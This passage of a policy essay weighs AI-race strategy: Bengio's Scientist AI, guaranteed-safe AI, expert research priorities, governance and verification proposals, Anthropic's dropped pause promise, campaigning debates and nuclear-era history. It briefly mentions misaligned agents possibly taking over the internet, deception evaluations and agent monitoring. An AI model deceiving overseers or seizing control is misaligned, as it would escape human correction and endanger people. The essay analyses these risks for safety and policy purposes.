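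The proof doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor, or mistakes caused by too little data. A more immediate problem is that Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling program must do but give no finished algorithm for it. The predictor's honesty depends on someone writing a program that can label a vast amount of text correctly.

When Wiblin raised the concern that Scientist AI would come too late, Bengio largely accepted the competitiveness requirement and argued that his design meets it. Developers could keep their neural networks, most of their data and their usual way of adjusting a network during training, but would change what the network learns to predict and how they label the data. LawZero is training small models from scratch to compare with ordinary models of the same size. It is also adapting existing models whose weights are public, which loses the mathematical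 guarantees but should show sooner whether honesty improves. The predictor could serve first as a guardrail for other companies' AI, long before anyone builds a complete replacement. Bengio added that the stakes justify trying even if nobody can promise that the work will finish in time.

Bengio has also changed the design's aims to suit demand. Fortune (2026) reports his view that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, are where companies "can make the fast buck". A pure predictor isn't an agent. He told Wiblin that his newer research turns the predictor into one by asking it which actions would achieve a user's goal safely, and that he expected similar guarantees to hold. But LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which accompanied the proof in July, states that the proof does not by itself cover larger agentic systems built on the predictor. The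 published case for safety is therefore weaker for the agent than for the pure predictor, although the agent is more likely to satisfy the market.

Bengio thinks Scientist AI could be more capable than current models, because a system that understands causes should cope better with unfamiliar situations. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would presumably invest in a design that gave them an advantage. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that companies are so intent on keeping up with each other that they consider only small changes to their current methods. If he is right, a method can be cheap to run and still go unused because no company has time to switch to it. The proof appeared in July, which weakened his first explanation, although a few months is not long for a company to change course.

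The project began with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, although Bengio gave Wiblin a figure of about $35 million. On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million, which suggests that neither government thinks it is too late to try. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the money will help establish a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada. The funding is enough for serious experiments, but Bengio estimates that a frontier-scale model would cost billions.

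### Guaranteed-safe AI

Bengio also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which proposes a more demanding standard. A developer would need a mathematical model of how an AI system's actions affect the world, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier checks a proof that the system's behaviour stays within those limits, at least in the world the model describes.

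For an AI that controls a power grid, engineers could model the generators, cables and demand, and require that no cable carries more current than it can bear. The verifier would approve a control program only with a proof that the program meets this requirement under all the conditions in the model. If the engineers forgot to include the effect of a heatwave on the cables, the grid could fail despite a flawless proof. It is far harder to write a model of human society, or a precise definition of harm that covers everything a general-purpose assistant might tell someone.

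Supporters argue that this need not take too long, because AI itself can do much of the modelling and proving. They also argue that the approach could protect power grids and other critical systems well before anyone can apply it to AGI. Their case for automated proofs looks much better in 2026 because AI systems can now write long proofs that a computer can check, so the verifier is less of an obstacle than it was two years ago. Choosing the right model and the right definition of harm remains difficult, and the same advances in AI have left less time to do it.

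Scientist AI shares some design choices with guaranteed-safe AI but has weaker requirements. Its predictor learns about the world from data, so nobody has to write a complete mathematical model, and its guardrail estimates the chance of harm without proving that there is none. Bengio told Wiblin that he now spends essentially all his time on Scientist AI, apart from his policy work. Guaranteed-safe AI meets the competitiveness requirement well in a few industries but poorly for general-purpose systems, at least without a law that holds every developer to the same standard.

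### Where experts would spend more money

If the expected race determines which technical work people value, experts should prefer methods that apply quickly to language models. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) offer a partial test in *Expert Survey*. They listed 105 areas of technical research and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew about. The 53 who responded, between December 2024 and March 2025, rated each area on how much solving its problems would reduce the risk of severe harm, and on whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. Multiplying the two average ratings gives each area a score out of 25.

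Much of the ranking fits the prediction. The top five areas were forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow, evaluations for weapons of mass destruction, evaluations for deception, monitoring of AI agents, and evaluations for cyberattacks. Theories of how neural networks learn filled the last three of the 76 places. Another 29 areas had too few ratings to be ranked.

Other results fit less well. Training one AI system on another's feedback is cheap and works on current models, but it came 69th, below two highly theoretical subjects that MIRI helped to develop. Embedded agency, which studies AI as part of the world it reasons about, came 59th, and decision theory came 53rd. Several leading proposals from Hubinger's 2020 comparison also did poorly, including debate, in which AI systems criticise each other's arguments for a human judge (32nd), and iterated amplification (47th). These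 methods suit language models, so suitability for them doesn't by itself explain what the experts valued.

The areas closest to guaranteed-safe AI ranked in the middle. Formal verification of AI systems came 54th, and building verifiable and robust AI architectures came 45th. The experts disagreed more about verifiable architectures than about anything else in the ranking. Their 12 ratings of its tractability, on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged 3.33 with a variance of 2.97, so many were near the two ends. Some experts thought $10 million would achieve a lot, and others thought it would achieve almost nothing.

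The exact ranks deserve little weight. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. If one had given it a 3, the area would have fallen to sixth place. The two-year limit also disadvantages slow research, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. An expert who expected a treaty and decades of delay could still rate theory as a poor use of $10 million over two years.

The survey also doesn't show where people work. An area can rank low because hundreds of researchers already work on it, which may partly explain why training on AI feedback scored low. A proper test of the prediction would count the staff and money in each area and check whether they move when expectations about the race change. O'Brien and colleagues report that Coefficient Giving had granted $25 million for tests of language-model agents and planned to spend $40 million across 21 technical areas.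 Those sums fit the prediction, but the Canadian and German commitment to Scientist AI is larger than both together, and developers' spending on their own safety teams could exceed all three.

### Other reasons to study language models

A researcher who has never thought about the race might still choose to study language models. She can run an experiment on one and learn within days whether her idea worked, while a theorist may wait years to learn that a definition was wrong. Many models are free to download, so a student can begin without anyone's permission. Quick experiments produce papers, which lead to jobs, and the best-paid jobs are at companies that build these models.

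The survey provides some evidence that quick feedback matters. Experts agreed most about evaluation, monitoring and interpretability, which tend to have concrete objectives. Several told O'Brien and colleagues that there were many opportunities for "measurable progress" in evaluation. These remarks are about how easy the work is to do and judge, so they would apply equally if there were only one AI company.

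Access to models explains less than it used to, because outsiders can now study good public models. It still matters for the most capable systems, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend subsidising access to them. Their survey provides little evidence about salaries, although five respondents volunteered that a lack of money for talented staff was the main obstacle in their area. High pay at developers would draw people towards language models whatever they believed about competition.

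Many researchers also think language models are the right thing to study. Christiano called advanced AI that resembles current systems "prosaic AI" and was more hopeful than MIRI about aligning it. The safety researchers in Field's survey were more inclined than others to believe that existing methods can produce AGI. If they are right, research on today's models will be useful whether AGI takes three years or thirty. Rapid progress in these models since 2020 has made this view much easier to defend.

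All these reasons favor the same projects as fatalism does, so a researcher's choice of project can't show which one persuaded her. Asking what she would study if governments had already agreed to delay AGI by twenty years would be more informative. She would probably carry on with language models if she chose them as the right object of study, but she should at least consider a safer design if she chose them because nothing else could be ready in time.

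### Working inside a frontier developer

If a method matters only when the leading companies use it, the obvious place to work is one of those companies. A researcher there can study unreleased models and show a new method to the people who will train the next one. A researcher elsewhere may have to publish the method and hope that those people read the paper. The companies' attractive salaries could also bias researchers toward this argument, which is a reason to examine it carefully.

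Similar reasoning has led people to start AI companies as well as join them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began partly because their founders worried about who would otherwise build AGI first. Their supporters argue that a careful company at the frontier can spend its revenue on safety, set an example and advise governments from experience. They also argue that if it stayed out, less careful companies would make the important decisions.

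Each new company also adds a competitor to the race. In the earlier example, a developer with a six-month lead could use a safety method that delayed it by 3.6 months and still be first. If a new company appears two months behind the leader, the same delay would put the newcomer ahead, however responsible it is. The newcomer can argue that falling behind a careful rival is less dangerous than falling behind a careless one, but the leader has to believe it. In its charter, OpenAI addressed this problem by promising to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. The promise left OpenAI to judge which projects deserved its help, and OpenAI and Anthropic were still rivals in 2026.

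This objection is weaker for a researcher who joins an existing company, since the company will keep racing without her. She could still speed it up by making its models more useful, as human feedback did. Her influence on safety is also uncertain. Amodei's account of recruits who spread good practices from one company to another suggests that employees have some power, and more than 1,200 of them signed the 2026 statement on slowing AI. But Bengio's conversations with people at the leading companies suggested that competition leaves them little attention for anything except small changes to current methods. A researcher with an improvement to existing models will probably find colleagues there who want it, while one who hopes to replace those models may do better at LawZero.

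Some work also benefits from independence. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer may have an incentive to understate what its model can do to meet regulatory standards. Its employees can test for hidden abilities, but outsiders have more reason to trust a test the company doesn't control. If Anthropic keeps its promise to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, some researchers will no longer need to join a developer to study its best models.

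The effect of a careful company like Anthropic on the race is a matter of judgement, because nobody can observe a 2026 in which it was never founded. People who think its rivals would have made the same progress within a few weeks will see little harm in the extra competitor, while those who think it brought AGI a year closer have to ask whether its example and its safety research were worth losing that year.

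## Governance research and campaigning

Governance researchers study the laws, agreements and company rules that affect how others build and use AI, and their expectations about the race also shape what they work on. Many assume that the race will continue and try to make it less dangerous. They assess company safety policies, design tests for dangerous abilities, draft laws that make developers disclose risks, or help society prepare, for instance by improving its defences against engineered viruses. Others look for ways to slow or end the race, such as limits on computing power, verification tools, treaties and plans for a halt.

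Someone who believes AI competition cannot be stopped will prefer work on company policies and public defences, because it is useful even if nobody slows down. Company policies have spread quickly. Anthropic published the first framework for managing catastrophic risks from its own models in 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026). California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish such frameworks.

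### Rules for a race that continues

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks how far a regulator could slow a leading developer without letting a rival overtake it. Gan's regulator promises that the chance of losing control of AI will never exceed about 1% a month, and that no new level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed.

The model represents the rival as a 12-month deadline, so the rival makes no decisions. The deadline is based on the AI Futures Project's judgement that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

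In Gan's main scenario, the most capable model would exceed the risk limit about 57 times over if nobody did any safety research. Bringing it within the limit means halving the risk 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the developer puts all its computing power into safety research and that research is as productive as the project's judgements imply, so all of them take about 17 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows another 12, so the developer has 30 months. It can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as estimated.

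The developer also needs computing power to build the models, so the true requirement is somewhat higher. Gan suggests that the developer spend the first months entirely on safety research and then follow the original schedule. Computing power quadruples every year in this scenario, so a developer that starts that schedule a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power to do what would have taken half, and most of the rest can go to safety. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to work, the plan cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so these figures are illustrations of the trade-off, not forecasts.

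The required productivity of safety research depends heavily on how quickly the rival is assumed to catch up. If the rival could catch up in three months, the research would have to be 82% as productive as estimated. An agreement that allowed five years of delay would lower the requirement to 22%. Gan's model can help estimate the value of such an agreement, but it does not cover how to reach one.

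### An off switch for AI

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) starts with the agreement. Barnett and Scher, of MIRI's technical governance team, list about 400 research questions under four ways that governments might respond to advanced AI. They rate each response for four dangers, including "lock-in", a lasting and harmful state of the world such as a global authoritarian regime.

| Scenario | What happens between rivals | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
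|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | They build the means to stop together, and later do so | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | The United States outruns them and takes control of AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Private companies go on competing, much as they do now | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Countries slow each other down by threatening to sabotage AI projects | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

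Barnett and Scher favour the first scenario. They use "off switch" to mean the technology, laws and institutions that would let governments halt AI development. They want these to be ready when governments want a halt, and don't assume that governments want one today. They argue that even people who aren't worried about alignment should want an off switch, because the monitoring involved would also help to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. They assume that rival governments can reach a common understanding of the risks and will accept monitoring.

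The table makes a halt look by far the safest choice, but it leaves out how likely each scenario is. Barnett and Scher themselves list "difficult to implement" and "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a halt. Their agenda also includes questions for people who expect a race, such as how the United States could measure its lead and how a national project could recognise that its strategy was too dangerous. A fatalist could work on those questions without accepting the rest of the agenda.

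Barnett and Scher doubt that investing heavily in protective technology would make a world of competing companies safe, as some people hope, because they think some technologies, such as biological weapons, are much easier to use for attack than to defend against. A difficulty with the sabotage scenario is that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models, but weak enough for rival governments to watch the projects and disrupt them.

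### What an inspector has to check

Verification matters to everyone who wants a slowdown, whether it lasts three months or thirty years. The difficulty depends on the rule. Gan lists what a regulator would have to observe for several of them:

- Under a complete pause, that no computing power is training or improving a model.
- Under a minimum share for safety research, which experiments count as safety research. A developer could mislabel them.
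- Under a rule that AI research may use only models at least nine months old, which model the researchers are using.
- Under a limit on risk, the risk itself, which outside assessors would have to estimate.

A complete pause would require the most of developers but may be the easiest of these to check. Gan cites research arguing that regulators can distinguish computing power used to train a model from computing power used to run one for customers. Barnett and Scher ask which chips governments would need to monitor after a halt began, and how to make sure nobody uses known chips to break it. Hidden work on algorithms remains the hardest part to check, as Carlsmith explained.

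Inspectors can also watch people. In September, Amodei proposed embedding evaluators inside companies with roughly the access employees have, and he compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. They would check how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. This could work well for a slowdown agreed between American companies, but rival countries would be much less willing to admit each other's inspectors. Seismology helped nuclear powers with a similar problem by detecting tests from a distance, but algorithms can't be detected that way.

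### Why MIRI turned to politics

MIRI spent most of its history on technical questions. Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided that he had been completely wrong, and by about 2003 MIRI was working on alignment. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the research programme MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". A year later Yudkowsky wrote that he could not see a way out through hard work alone.

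At that point MIRI had little hope for politics either. Until 2023, an enforceable international agreement looked so difficult that MIRI had much more hope in alignment research, despite its slow progress. Then GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 proved more capable than some of its staff had expected, which made alignment research seem less likely to finish in time. In a poll that autumn, the median MIRI researcher expected AGI in nine years.

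The public and policymakers also took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's TIME article calling for a worldwide moratorium was the magazine's most-read page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a Senate forum where Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

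MIRI wrote that policy efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. Its objective became a worldwide shutdown of frontier development, according to *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024). If governments wouldn't yet agree to a moratorium, the fallback was an off switch.

The evidence for this new hope was thin. A popular article and a good discussion in the Senate show that people will listen, but not that they will accept inspections. One member of MIRI dissented in the announcement itself, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the long run, and that better technical arguments aimed at regulators and developers would achieve more over the next few years than appeals to the public. A reader worried that MIRI would discourage people from doing technical research without gaining political influence. Barnett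 and Scher's agenda partly addresses the dissenter's objection, since many of its questions are technical and it is aimed at national security officials.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic initially tried to combine racing with a promise to stop. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, the company made conditional commitments, such as protecting a model better against misuse and theft if it became able to help people make biological weapons. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, in which Anthropic wrote that the system implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't meet its own safety requirements in time.

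Anthropic's promise always had an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a "clearly bad actor" whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. According to Williams and Freund, the second version broadened the exception, so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

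Anthropic removed the promise on 24 February 2026. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the overall risk depends on several developers. It argues that if one paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

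In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) credited the old policy with leading it to develop better filters against requests for help with weapons. But the danger thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. By 2025 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. A long laboratory trial didn't show that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but the results were too uncertain to do that. It also said that American politics had turned against regulation and that some later safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide. The research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting a model from the most capable foreign intelligence services was "currently not possible".

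Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, gives its fullest defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing in a personal capacity. He says the old policy was distorting Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed the next threshold might have forced the company to stop for years, so staff felt enormous pressure to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think they made any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He also thinks that a pause by Anthropic alone would mostly look like crying wolf, and that some companies not far behind would see it as an opportunity.

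These arguments are mainly about unilateral restraint. Anthropic wrote that effective government action was "both necessary and achievable", which a fatalist would deny. Karnofsky is closer to fatalism, since he doesn't see the race as a coordination problem and thinks it implausible that the other developers would slow down too. But he acknowledges that this could change, and that stopping alone to raise the alarm might one day be Anthropic's best option.

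The policy still commits Anthropic to delaying a highly capable model, as needed, in two cases. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when all competitors with such models can make a strong case that theirs are safe and Anthropic cannot yet match them. Neither case applies if even one careless competitor is close behind, which is when people worry most about a race.

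Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to think it better than keeping a promise that Anthropic would probably break. They also point out that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds everyone. Other critics felt misled. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

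### Slowing down, by how much?

Seven months later, Amodei argued that developers had to slow down. He still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because nobody would have known what to do with the time. Studying 2023 models to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal, so one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the whole internet.

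This is a change of view about both the value of time and what competition allows. In November Amodei went further by proposing legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block dangerous releases or training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using each much stronger model to improve the next one. The proposals address much of Williams and Freund's complaint, since all of them would bind Anthropic's American competitors too.

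Anthropic also acted alone. Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, and would try a 14-day wait before using new models for this kind of research. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In February, the company had dropped its advance promise to pause, so outsiders have to trust that it would stop.

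*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what these steps would achieve. The project expects the six-week delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, probably mostly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. It thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. If the 14-day wait applied to each new model while AI is taking over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

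Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and says little about China in reaching that conclusion. Lifland's main objection is that making the risks that small would take many years of slowing down. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a very small risk probably requires an international agreement. The project therefore recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

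In Gan's terms, Lifland expects safety research to be less productive than Amodei does. A developer with a year's lead may have enough time if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right, even excellent American rules would reduce the danger only somewhat. Lifland's plan is also risky. By the project's own estimate, a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that has stopped, so American negotiators would have to reach a deal within that time, while their position weakened every month.

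Other critics doubt that a company in Anthropic's position should be setting the pace. Karpf notes that it was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei first called for restraint. Amodei admits that leading gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals' safety practices but also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic encourages others both to be safer and to race towards superintelligence. He considers this a bad trade-off when even the best current safety practices are "woefully inadequate", especially since Amodei accepts that a company can still set an example from second place.

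A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was astonished that people discussed the February change at such length without mentioning how much Anthropic's leaders stood to gain when the company sold shares. That financial interest is a reason to examine the leaders' arguments carefully, but it doesn't show that the arguments are wrong.

### Tegmark's two camps

The physicist Max Tegmark argued in 2025 that the AI safety community was splitting into two camps. People in the first consider superintelligence inevitable because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, and conclude that their own company or country should build it first and safely. People in the second think racing is too dangerous and want to prevent it. In Tegmark's experience, the first camp tends to favour voluntary commitments, while the second wants binding safety standards like those for medicines.

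Both camps had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. As a test, in 2025 he asked the heads of all the American frontier developers to sign a new statement against racing to superintelligence, and none did. The refusals show that the two camps agreed less than the 2023 statement had suggested, but not why each developer's head refused. Someone might object to a statement's wording or timing without believing that superintelligence is inevitable.

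Some researchers reply that many people belong to neither camp. One called racing to AGI bad and had signed letters supporting red lines and an AI treaty, but doubted that a pause now was the best way to achieve those goals. In an informal online poll with 39 votes, 26% wanted some form of pause now and 21% wanted one when a particular event occurred or AI crossed a threshold. Another 13% wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 31% wanted other kinds of regulation, and only 5% wanted to speed up development in a safe American laboratory. A critic answered that the voters included no major funders or donors, so the poll was weak evidence about the people who control the money. Both points seem fair. Amodei is harder to place after his November essay, because he wants binding laws and a slower pace but still calls a pause infeasible.

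Tegmark's division describes what people will support in public better than what they believe. It combines the view that superintelligence is inevitable with the wish to build it first, but a researcher can easily hold one without the other, and many people who think the race can't be stopped would be glad if it were.

A commenter on Karnofsky's post describes an earlier split, which may have affected more careers. In about 2023, some people wanted to tell policymakers that AI was already advancing too fast and urge them to limit the computing power used for training. Others preferred to first build tests for dangerous abilities and get companies to promise safeguards if a model failed them. The commenter guesses that roughly 60% of the field's talent and funding went to the second plan. Another commenter thought this estimate was too high because many people went on studying misalignment,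 but nobody offered a count.

### The danger of asking too early

Many of the people who chose tests and promises in 2023 thought a pause was possible but would work better later, and some still do. A later pause would let researchers study more powerful models. By then there should also be clearer evidence of danger, so more people would support a pause and it might last longer. The principle that nobody should build a system that tests show to be dangerous is also acceptable to more people than an immediate ban. If campaigners demand a ban before there is clear evidence and nothing terrible happens, politicians may not listen the next time. For these reasons, one researcher who signed the 2023 open letter for a pause later considered it somewhat premature.

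Anthropic's experience counts against waiting for clearer evidence. It adopted a conditional pause, but when its models approached the thresholds, its staff couldn't tell whether the models had crossed them. Karnofsky expects this uncertainty to last a long time. A law could require developers to prove that a model is safe, so that inconclusive results would stop them, but legislators would have to support such a law before the evidence was clear. Treaties also take years to negotiate, so convincing proof may come too late to act on.

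Whether campaigners should ask for a pause now or wait depends on how much a failed campaign damages the next one, and there is little evidence about that. In an invented example, campaigners have a 5% chance of getting a pause if they ask now and a 20% chance if they wait two years, but failing now reduces the later chance to 15%. Asking both times gives them about a 19% chance overall (5% + 95% × 15%), so waiting is slightly better. But if there is a 30% chance that dangerous AI arrives during those two years, waiting gives them only 14%, while asking both times gives them about 15%.

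A failed campaign might even help. The commenter who described the 2023 split didn't think a short pause would have been useful in itself, but would have supported one to make later pauses easier to get. In early 2026, another commenter objected that Anthropic treats political will as outside its influence, when Amodei could help create it by saying publicly that a pause was possible and desirable. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Karpf says Sam Altman and Elon Musk received the call favourably, which suggests that the objection had some force.

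### Why some researchers stay quiet

Some safety researchers agree that a slowdown would be good but won't campaign for one. Some of them fear for their careers. Tegmark reports that someone at a leading company would have signed the 2025 statement if not for the professional consequences. Others worry that public pressure would harm their work, because a company that wants to look safe may reward projects that impress the public over better ones that are harder to explain. This is a serious concern for alignment research because it is so technical. Public anger could also make AI safety a partisan issue and prevent legislators from agreeing on rules they might otherwise have passed quietly.

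Some researchers are also put off by the people already campaigning. In his January essay, Amodei complained that some of the least sensible people had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024 and had called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. One alignment researcher found it demoralising to watch campaigners get attention for overconfident claims and then use it to say that work like his didn't help. These are reasons to want better campaigners, but the campaign won't get them if careful researchers stay away.

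Organisations that test AI have a better reason to stay silent. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, described its approach as boring and neutral, explaining without trying to persuade. If METR doesn't campaign for a particular outcome, companies may be more willing to let its evaluators in, and governments may be more likely to believe their results. But a group can report uncomfortable findings plainly and still be neutral, and some METR staff have called for regulation.

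Researchers who are too unsure about the timing to campaign for an immediate pause can still say publicly that a coordinated slowdown would be much safer than a race, if governments could arrange one. This could inform a minister considering a treaty, who may already know how hard treaties are but not whether AI experts would support one.

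## Physicists who thought the bomb was coming anyway

From 1939, physicists who feared nuclear weapons had to decide what to do about rivals whose work they couldn't see. Some tried to keep discoveries secret, some helped to build the weapons first, and a few refused. Others looked for ways to detect nuclear tests, hoping for a treaty to ban them. Historians now know much of what the rivals were doing, so they can check the physicists' guesses.

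### Szilard's secrecy campaign

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about nuclear weapons since the mid-1930s. If a neutron could split an atom and release two more neutrons, each of those could split another atom, and the chain reaction might cause an enormous explosion. In January 1939, Szilard learned that chemists in Berlin had split uranium, and he feared that Nazi Germany would build a bomb. He and a few friends asked physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on the subject, the historian Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*. Under their proposal, journals would record the date of each paper, so that nobody lost credit, but would delay printing it. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

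Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, first answered "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was unlikely and considered publication basic to scientific morality. But he agreed to go along with the majority, and by early April several leading physicists in America and Britain had promised to cooperate.

Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join a pact to withhold results. They found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to such an unusual agreement, and if others published first, they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They thought bombs were many years away, and a mistaken news report suggested that the Americans had already published the main result. They also shared Fermi's belief that laboratories everywhere were studying the neutrons released by fission. According to Weart, when the French published their first result in March,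 only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment. An agreement between the two laboratories might have kept the crucial number of neutrons released per fission secret for a while.

On 22 April 1939 the French team published their estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons, which made a chain reaction look possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany then wrote to their governments, and both countries began official research. The French team had published partly because they expected others to publish similar results anyway, and their paper helped start the competition that Szilard feared. Germany might have begun soon anyway, since its own chemists had discovered fission.

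In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so graphite, a form of carbon, could slow neutrons in a reactor without stopping the chain reaction. Szilard, still pressing for secrecy, asked Fermi not to publish this. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, persuaded him to keep it secret. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly and turned to heavy water, a rare substance they never got enough of. Weart thinks the withheld figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Some historians are less sure, because another German physicist traced the error to impurities and officials thought purer graphite would cost too much.

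By June 1940 France was falling, and American physicists accepted the secrecy that many had rejected a year earlier. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin arranged for journals to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any help from the government. In 1942, however, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that fission papers had disappeared from foreign journals, guessed why, and urged Stalin to build a bomb.

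Szilard's campaign shows that competing scientists can hold back together, even without a law. But he wanted to slow Germany down, and he was also urging the American government to fund fission research.

### The German bomb that never came

The United States started the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, largely because scientists feared that Germany would build one first. But by 1942 German officials had decided against an industrial effort to make a bomb, and their scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Americans didn't know this, so their fear was reasonable for most of the war.

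Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he wanted the Allies to be able to deter Hitler from using an atomic bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, but he explains in an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat* that he stayed because he couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. When he learned late that year that Germany had abandoned its project, he resigned, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

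Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany, yet they stayed. The reason they most often gave him was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared that leaving would damage their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work. This is one man's memory after 40 years, but it suggests that people who start a project because they fear a rival may continue it for other reasons.

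Rotblat's departure doesn't seem to have delayed the bomb, which is what someone who believes in replaceability would expect. He also couldn't influence his colleagues by leaving, because the head of intelligence at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, forbade him to discuss his reasons. He had more influence later, when he helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control.

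Some scientists who stayed tried to change how the government used the bomb. In June 1945, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control. It proposed demonstrating the bomb to United Nations representatives in a desert or on a barren island. It said governments could then prevent an arms race by rationing uranium ore or tracking every pound of uranium mined.

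They also argued that if control by treaty was unlikely, the United States should postpone even a demonstration of the bomb. Its rivals, they thought, would enter the race "only reluctantly" while unsure that a bomb could work.

The government rejected this advice and bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. Franck and colleagues had predicted that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. But Franck's group didn't know that Soviet spies were already sending Stalin details of the project. Postponing the demonstration would therefore have gained less time than they hoped, although Stalin greatly expanded his programme only after Hiroshima.

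### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 led some American scientists to call for a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which would use an atomic bomb to ignite a much larger explosion. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to begin an all-out effort to build one. In October the General Advisory Committee (1949) unanimously advised against it, even though its members thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of success within five years.

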